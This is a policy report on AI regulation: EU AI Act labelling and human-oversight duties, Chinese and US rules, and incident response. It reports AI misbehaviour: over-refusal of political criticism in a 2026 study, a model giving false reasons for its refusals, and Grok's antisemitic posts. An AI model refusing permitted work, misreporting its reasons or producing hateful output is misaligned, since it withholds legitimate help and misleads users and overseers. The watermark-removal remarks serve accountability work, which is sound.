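| Memory | Remembers last week's break-up | Does not use personal details after 12 hours or in a new session | New York Article 48 |
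| Ending a session | Says "Leaving already?" | Stops as soon as she asks | China |
| Crisis | Tells her that things will look better tomorrow | Refers her to a crisis line, while the provider alerts a parent | California SB 1119; China |

This version keeps very little of the friend persona. The maker's simplest option is to give it to minors and anyone whose age hasn't been checked, and to keep the original for adults who pass an age check. The adult version can still have opinions, a memory and a sense of humour, though in China it must also avoid fostering dependence, and its political answers must follow the content rules. Its bluntness helps there, because a persona that tells a user his business plan is bad is much less likely to count as "excessively catering" than one that calls every plan brilliant.

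## Labelling outputs and providing human oversight

The maker of the example assistant may offer adults in the EU its persona of a blunt old friend who shares opinions, but Article 50 of the AI Act requires the maker to let them know that they are talking to an AI. Article 50 also covers AI-generated text, images and audio published outside the chat, such as a newspaper's AI-written article about an election. If the assistant is used as a high-risk system, the Act also requires human oversight, so that someone can overrule an output before it leads to an applicant being turned down for a job.

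### Telling users they are dealing with an AI

Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Breaking it can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). On 20 July, the European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines explain each duty but do not bind the courts.

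The first duty falls on providers of systems meant to interact directly with people. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The word "assistant", a line in the terms and conditions, or "this system uses LLMs" does not count as a notice. The Commission expects periodic reminders where users may become attached to a product, as with the companion services that several US states regulate. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about whether it is one. If a user tells the old friend persona "You must have gone through this yourself", it should probably explain that it hasn't.

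A provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, which under the guidelines means that an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding tool sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the general public, including children, probably does not. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. If it phones a clinic to book an appointment, it has to tell the receptionist that it is an AI and which patient it represents.

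### Marks that software can read

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect the mark. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Spelling corrections, translations and computer code need no mark, but summaries do.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to meet this duty and the labelling duties below. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models. The transparency code requires images, audio, video and formatted documents to carry both digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file) and a watermark that people cannot perceive. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata.

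A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method in which a secret key and the preceding word split the vocabulary in two at each step, and the model slightly favours one part. Suppose the parts are equal and 62% of the words in a marked answer come from the favoured one. A 200-word answer would then contain 124 favoured words, compared with about 100 by chance, and fewer than one unmarked text in 2,000 would score so high. A 50-word answer would contain 31 instead of 25, and about 6% of unmarked texts would score at least that high, so short text is hard to mark reliably. The code exempts text of up to 200 tokens (the units in which models write), or about 150 English words, so a brief reply to "Is abortion wrong?" needs no watermark, but an essay on the subject does.

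The code requires watermarks to withstand paraphrasing as far as technically feasible, but a determined user may still remove one. Platforms that only host other people's content have no duty under Article 50 to look for marks or keep them. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says the code does not make clear who would be liable if somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and it spreads.

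By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that a newsroom can check a suspicious text without trying every company's tool. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

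### Deepfakes and satire

Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The duty applies whatever the deployer's intentions, and a provider's invisible watermark does not satisfy it. The Commission offers free, optional icons for this purpose, including one for entirely AI-generated content and one for human work modified with AI.

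The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented voter explaining why she has changed parties would therefore need a label, but a video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. This reading serves the law's purpose, because a video of an invented voter can deceive people as well as a fake video of a real politician can. But it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of the word, and a court might not accept it.

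Art, fiction and satire get a lighter rule. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A notice before a film would presumably be enough, even with no label during the scenes. The lighter rule applies only if it is evident to the audience that the work is artistic or satirical. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies.

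This favours broad satire over deadpan. A video of a party leader riding a giant snail to parliament is evidently a joke. A fake news bulletin in which she announces a tax on umbrellas may be funnier, but it probably needs a full label, which would give the joke away. The case for the stricter rule is that some viewers will miss the joke, particularly once the clip is shared beyond the comedian's own page. The lighter rule also covers only images, audio and video. For an AI-written satirical column, the test is whether its purpose is to inform the public, which under the guidelines includes communicating opinions.

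### Text on matters of public interest

Deployers must label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, public health and fundamental rights. This rule covers an AI-written editorial on abortion law, but not the example assistant's answer to one user, because only that user sees it.

The text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. An editor exercising control must be able to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spell-check does not count, and neither does a review by another AI system or an editorial policy that exists only on paper. The publisher must make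 it easy to find the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible. The exemption no longer applies if anyone uses AI to change the substance after approval.

The exemption replaces disclosure with accountability. Readers who object to an article can complain to a named publisher, as they could if a journalist had written it. But the review has to establish only that the facts are right, not that the article is balanced, and readers may never learn that its angle came from a model.

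They may lose less protection than it seems. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages did not significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The warnings of bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested did weaken persuasion. A warning about bias may therefore protect readers better than a label saying that an AI wrote the text, but Article 50 requires only the label.

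### China's labels

China's measures on labelling AI-generated and synthetic content have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of content, including chatbot text and cloned voices, and hidden labels in the metadata of files. The hidden label identifies the service that made the content and includes a reference number for the content.

Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers whether content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so, depending on the evidence. The EU's Article 50 does not give platforms these duties. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A service may supply content without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

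The Chinese measures contain no exemption for text that an editor has reviewed, and no lighter rule for satire. This makes them simpler to apply and harder to evade, but the measures also make speech easier to trace. Investigators could use the reference number on a satirical picture of an official to find the service that made it, then use the service's records to find the user. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, advise providers not to process information about who created the content when they mark it.

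### US laws on election deepfakes

More than two dozen US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most require a disclaimer during a set period before the vote, while a few, including Minnesota and Texas, ban some deceptive deepfakes outright. Several have been challenged in court.

California passed two laws on deceptive election content in 2024. AB 2839 restricted materially deceptive election content and allowed satire only with a label. In a video, the label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign advertisement, sued, arguing that such a label would fill his screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025. The other law, AB 2655, required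 large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez held that same August that it was overridden by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

In early 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law as well, in a suit brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. A federal appeals court declined to suspend Minnesota's ban in 2025, but it did not decide whether the ban violated free speech.

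The EU's lighter rule avoids the defect that Kohls complained of, a label so large that it would fill the screen and spoil the work. An American version might still fail, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make satirists disclose that their work is satire. A state has a better chance with a narrow law against faked statements about when and where to vote, because these are factually false and can prevent people from voting.

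### What a human overseer must be able to do

From 2 December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. To the extent appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
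- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Stop the system safely.

Suppose the hiring assistant ranks the applicant with the headscarf ninth, and only eight people get interviews. The recruiter should know from the instructions that rankings based on video can reflect clothing, and must be able to move the applicant up or set the ranking aside. But Article 14 does not generally require anyone to check each decision, so a recruiter who looks only at the top eight will never see the ninth application.

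Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell its workers before using such a system on them, and tell applicants that the system helps make decisions about them.

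Authority is the condition most likely to be granted formally but missing in practice. If a recruiter has to explain to her manager every time she overrides the ranking, but not when she accepts it, she has an incentive to accept it. An employer can remove that incentive by instead asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including both overrides and acceptances.

### Colorado's right to human review

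From January, Colorado's SB 26-189 will let people request human review after an adverse decision. The 2024 Act it replaced also provided for human review on appeal, where technically feasible.

A job applicant in Denver could ask a person to review her rejection if a hiring tool contributed to it. In Berlin, the AI Act would give her a right to an explanation in many cases, but not to a new decision. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention, but mainly where a significant decision was based solely on automated processing.

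A right to ask for review helps only those who use it, and someone who never suspects that her headscarf affected the ranking may not ask. Review also tends to correct one decision at a time. If ten rejected women each get a different reviewer, what they have in common may go unnoticed. An employer should therefore compare the requests it receives across groups, and also look at rejected applicants who did not ask for review.

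### Do reviewers correct a slanted recommendation?

Experiments give little reason to assume that human reviewers correct biased AI outputs. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for interview, sometimes with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor or unimportant.

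The participants were not choosing people they would have to work with, so real recruiters might take more care. But professionals followed a discriminatory AI system as often as a fair one in a hiring and lending experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Gaudeul and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran the experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Using the fair system made the professionals' choices less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

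Task design also affects how well people catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error created work. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

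These results are a reason to put more effort into removing bias from the system than into finding a vigilant reviewer. Some changes to the review process may also help. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes rose by 13% when participants took a test of unconscious associations first. An employer could also have recruiters record their own judgement before they see the ranking, so that they can compare the two.

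### When there is no agreed right answer

In all these experiments, people could judge recommendations by the standard that an applicant's race or sex should not decide who gets an interview. Oversight is harder when people disagree about the standard itself. Suppose a school uses the example assistant to mark essays on whether abortion should be legal. It gives an essay against legal abortion 58 out of 100, and the teacher raises the mark to 66. She may have corrected the model's slant or added her own, and nobody can look up the right mark to find out which.

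The school can still check whether the model and the teacher treat both sides alike by writing pairs of essays with equally good arguments and opposite conclusions, mixing them in with the others, and comparing the marks. It can also ask a second teacher, who disagrees with the first about abortion, to mark a sample without seeing the earlier marks. If the two teachers give similar marks and the model does not, the model is the more likely source of the slant. If the teachers' marks differ in line with their opinions, the school needs a clearer marking scheme, which a different model would not provide.

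Counting overrides is less informative. If teachers raise 30 marks on one side and 10 on the other, they disagree with the model in a consistent direction, but the count does not show whether the teachers or the model is biased. A low count does not show that the model is fair either, since the teachers may share its slant or defer to its marks.

A reviewer can also choose not to rely on the system at all. The school might let it check spelling and structure in these essays but have teachers assess the arguments. Teachers may not be neutral, but a pupil who thinks her mark is unfair can then ask the person who decided it for reasons.

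### A newspaper's election analysis

Suppose a regional newspaper in the EU asks the example assistant for a 900-word analysis of an election. The draft gives the results correctly and attributes the governing party's losses to its plan to relax the abortion law. The newspaper is the deployer, and the text informs the public on a matter of public interest, so the text needs a label unless the review meets the conditions.

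The political editor compares the figures with the official results. She then looks for evidence for the explanation and finds an exit poll in which 12% of voters who left the party mentioned abortion and 41% mentioned housing costs. She rewrites the explanation, adds that the poll can't prove why people switched, and approves the article. The newspaper names its publisher and gives contact details on its website. These steps should qualify the article for the exemption, but small changes to the process could disqualify it.

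| What happens to the text | Is a label required? |
|---|---|
| The editor checks the claims, rewrites the explanation and approves the article | No |
| An editor corrects the grammar and approves it | Yes |
| A second AI model checks the facts and an editor glances at the result | Yes |
| After approval, an AI tool rewrites the opening for the website | Yes, unless an editor reviews the new version |
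| A journalist writes the analysis and AI adds a summary that nobody checks | Yes, for the summary |
| AI translates the approved article and an editor reviews the translation | No |

A busy newsroom is most likely to fall into the second row. The draft's figures were all correct, so an editor who checked only the numbers could have approved the misleading explanation. To resist the draft's framing, the editor could write down her own explanation of the result before reading the draft. She could also ask the assistant to analyse the same figures with the parties' names exchanged, and see whether the explanation changes. The exemption requires neither step. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, suggests that a general warning would not be enough. In its experiments, which had 2,582 participants, people who wrote with slanted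 suggestions moved towards the AI's position even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories to the Code of Practice must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how they ensure adequate review, but they need not record each review. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. Several Lithuanian and Greek news publishers have signed the code's section for deployers.

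That record might not settle a complaint about one article, however. A written procedure shows what the newspaper intends to do, and under the guidelines the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. To prove that the review took place, the newspaper should keep:

- The assistant's draft and the version the editor approved, with her changes visible.
- A list of the claims she checked and the source she used for each.
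- Her name and the time of approval.
- The published text, so that anyone can check for later changes.

Software newsrooms already use can save most of this automatically. Notes that identify confidential sources belong in a separate file, so the newspaper can show an authority the review without exposing the sources. If the editor runs out of time on election night, the newspaper can publish the draft with a label and remove it once she has properly reviewed the text.

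## Operating under conflicting national rules and responding to failures

Because an answer that satisfies one country's law may break another's, the example assistant's maker can't always correct a wrong answer for all users at once, as a newspaper can with a flawed election analysis. Suppose users in Berlin, Chicago and Shanghai all ask the assistant "Is Taiwan a country?"

Whether Taiwan is a country is partly a question of fact. It has its own elected government, army and currency, but the People's Republic of China claims it, and only about a dozen states formally recognise it. The answer also depends on how "country" is defined, and international lawyers disagree about whether a country needs recognition by other states.

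| Answer | EU | US, public chat | US, Energy Department contract | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Permitted | Permitted | Probably penalised, because the user did not request a side | Penalised |
| "No, it is part of China" | Permitted | Permitted | Probably penalised, for the same reason | Permitted, and the only safe direct answer |
| The facts above and the main views | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, and the closest to a required answer | Probably penalised if it includes the case for independence |
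| A refusal | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, if the assistant treats both sides alike | Probably permitted, but too many refusals fail the official test |

A one-sided answer that is otherwise legal could expose a company to a deception claim in the EU or the US if the company advertises its assistant as neutral. Some EU countries also ban certain speech. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, France and several other member states, while the First Amendment generally protects it in the US.

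### Ways to comply

The most thorough method is to train a separate model for each region. It is also the most expensive, because the company has to repeat post-training and testing whenever it improves the main model. The legal risk is that training data or answers from the Chinese version end up in the version it sells elsewhere. Under the FTC's proposed theory, that could count as deception if customers didn't know. US agencies may also ask vendors what they changed for foreign regulators.

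Regional system prompts and filters cost much less, and engineers can reverse them quickly. But a filter alone would not get the assistant through China's assessment, which tests the model's output before any filtering. Users may also not realise that the answer depends on where they are. For products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires an omission, the response must tell users what type of information is missing and why. A company that followed this policy in China could withhold its answer about Taiwan, but it could not present the official position as settled fact. OpenAI makes these promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, but a government that adapts its technology for its own citizens must still respect the company's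 broader limits, such as those on persecution and mass surveillance.

A company that withdraws from a market loses its income there and may leave users with products that give only the official view. Withdrawing doesn't always end the company's legal duties. The EU AI Act covers foreign providers when people use their system's output in the EU, so a company that blocks European users could still have duties if an American customer used its assistant to assess applicants for a job in Berlin.

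The company could instead let users select a viewpoint, such as the Chinese government's or the Taiwanese government's. Someone would have to write and test every option. A menu of viewpoints fits the Energy Department's clause, which allows a perspective that a user explicitly requests, but in China the menu could not lawfully include a view that supports Taiwanese independence. In the EU, a stored choice might reveal a user's political opinions, which data protection law treats as sensitive. People who never change the setting may also stop seeing the other side's arguments.

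Setting out several views is the easiest way to serve the EU and the US with one model. Outside China, this approach can create false balance, and the company has to choose which views to include. In China, it fails on subjects such as Taiwan. It is probably most sensible to present the main views by default elsewhere, and either to offer a separate model in China or to stay out of that market. If the company enters the Chinese market, it has to accept telling users there less than it tells users elsewhere.

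### Refusals outside the countries that restrict speech

A separate Chinese model helps only if the main model doesn't already follow other countries' speech restrictions. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested for this. The Board is an expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust. Board member Nic Suzor led the research with staff members Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver.

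In March 2026 the researchers tested ten models: Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast, and Llama 4 Maverick. They used seven prompts, all in English:

- Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest.
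- Two asked for a justification of violence or a limerick depicting it.

The prompts concerned four targets, such as a named leader or a ruling party, in each of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers.

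On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% for restrictive places and 0% for permissive ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%. GPT-5.2's rates were nearly equal, at 24% and 23%, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. Refusals to give opinions (41% for both groups) and to write about violence (over 90% for both) did not differ significantly between the groups.

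The study shows that refusals correlate with speech restrictions, but not that the restrictions spread through training data. The Oversight Board states that it cannot determine the cause, which might be training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, also describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May, that offers some evidence for training data. That study found that US models are vulnerable to foreign controls when developers train them on non-English text that governments have influenced. ChatGPT replied that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that this depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence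 chatbots.

But training data is unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the Board's results. Google made both Gemini 3 Flash, which refused no critical material, and Gemini 3 Pro, which refused 30% of it for restrictive places. The refusals don't closely follow the law either. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of speech. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting President Erdoğan, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against him.

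The wording of the prompts suggests another explanation. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in, for example, Thailand. The researchers sent it from an Australian internet address, but the prompt did not mention Australia, so a model might have treated the user as someone in Thailand who could go to prison. This would fit the higher refusal rates for flyers than for limericks, and the many refusals that mentioned people's safety. The Board worries about a protester in Brisbane who wants a flyer criticising Saudi Arabia, but it did not test that request.

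Concern for users' safety would not excuse misleading explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes responded that it could not make protest material about any world leader, yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law or government request has influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. The company should write this notice itself, based on the rule it applied, because a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable.

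### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok's failure in July 2025 was antisemitic output, not excessive refusal. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also has an account on X that publicly answers people who mention it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI updated the code behind this account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI later said the update had accidentally restored old instructions. One told Grok to "not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Landes's *xAI Issues Public Apology After Grok’s Antisemitic Meltdown*.

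The update was live for 16 hours. During that time Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories about Hollywood and called itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). On 8 July, xAI announced that it was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). It paused Grok's replies that evening and later removed the old code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

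Musk and xAI gave different explanations. On 9 July Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", whereas xAI later blamed the old instructions. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model.

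All three explanations could be partly right, because instructions can bring out something a model learned in training. But they call for different repairs, since engineers can delete an instruction in minutes, while removing what a model has learned may require retraining. Grok had also shown warning signs in May 2025, when it denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then published the prompt, according to Michigan Public, but this did not prevent the failure in July.

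### How governments responded

Turkey acted first, but over different posts. On 9 July a court blocked some of Grok's content after authorities said it had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values (Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025)). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace and gives the number of posts as about 50.

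In September a second order banned access to Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, reported that the issuing court was not yet known. X had not enforced the order when Bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. The order did not cover the separate chatbot built into X.

The European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act because it has designated X as a very large platform. It confirmed on 10 July that it was in touch with X and national authorities (Euronews, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*, 2025). Four days later it summoned xAI's representatives to a technical meeting (Kolodny, *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*).

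On 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a formal request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a press release reprinted by IT-Online. In November a Commission spokesperson called Grok's output "appalling" and said X was obliged to act on the risks (Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025)).

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent it a risk report before doing so. These questions could also cover hate speech, but the announcement does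 not list the antisemitic posts among the suspected failures.

No decision on those posts has followed. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for deceptive blue checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and withholding data from researchers. X is challenging that fine at the EU's General Court with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Grok investigation was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk.

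### A response procedure

A company should first decide whether an answer is wrong everywhere or only unlawful in one country. Praise for Hitler would break any sensible rule for the example assistant, so its maker should correct it for all users. An insult to the Turkish president is different, because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Vedat Şorli v Turkey* (2021) that a conviction for insulting the president had violated free expression. If a Turkish court orders the company to block such an answer, the company may have to comply in Turkey, but it should not retrain the model for everyone else. The Oversight Board describes country-specific blocking as a less restrictive response that social media companies have already tried.

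To detect a failure early, the company can test every change to the instructions and release it to a few users first. If the assistant sends 500,000 replies an hour and a faulty update makes 1 in 1,000 of them hateful, a full release would produce about 8,000 hateful replies in 16 hours. A two-hour trial with 1% of the traffic would produce about 10, enough to raise an alarm if the company checks the replies automatically.

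The company should then roll back to the last version that passed its tests, which is safer than writing a new instruction under pressure. If no safe version is available, it should pause the service, as xAI did. It needs a separate fallback version for China, since the version that works in Germany could break Chinese law.

Before removing any posts, the company should save copies of them, along with the full instructions, the model version, the filter settings and the time of each change. Investigators may need this record much later, as the Commission's request in September showed. The record may contain private messages, so only people investigating the failure should have access to it.

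The company then has to notify the relevant authorities, which depend on the place and product. In China that is the internet regulator, and in the US it may include a federal agency that bought the model. In the EU, a signatory to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models generally has 15 days to report a serious incident in which its model contributed to a breach of fundamental rights law, though not every hateful reply would qualify. The company should also tell users who received the faulty answers, especially if they might have relied on them.

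The company should test the possible causes of the failure. It can ask the model the same questions under the old and new instructions, then ask an earlier model those questions under the new instructions. If the hateful replies occur only with the new instructions, those instructions triggered them. If the earlier model gives no such replies under the new instructions, the newer model's training probably contributed as well. The company should publish the results and every instruction the live system received, including any that its code adds to the main prompt. Where it has blocked an answer under a court order, it should name the court and the law in its notice to users.
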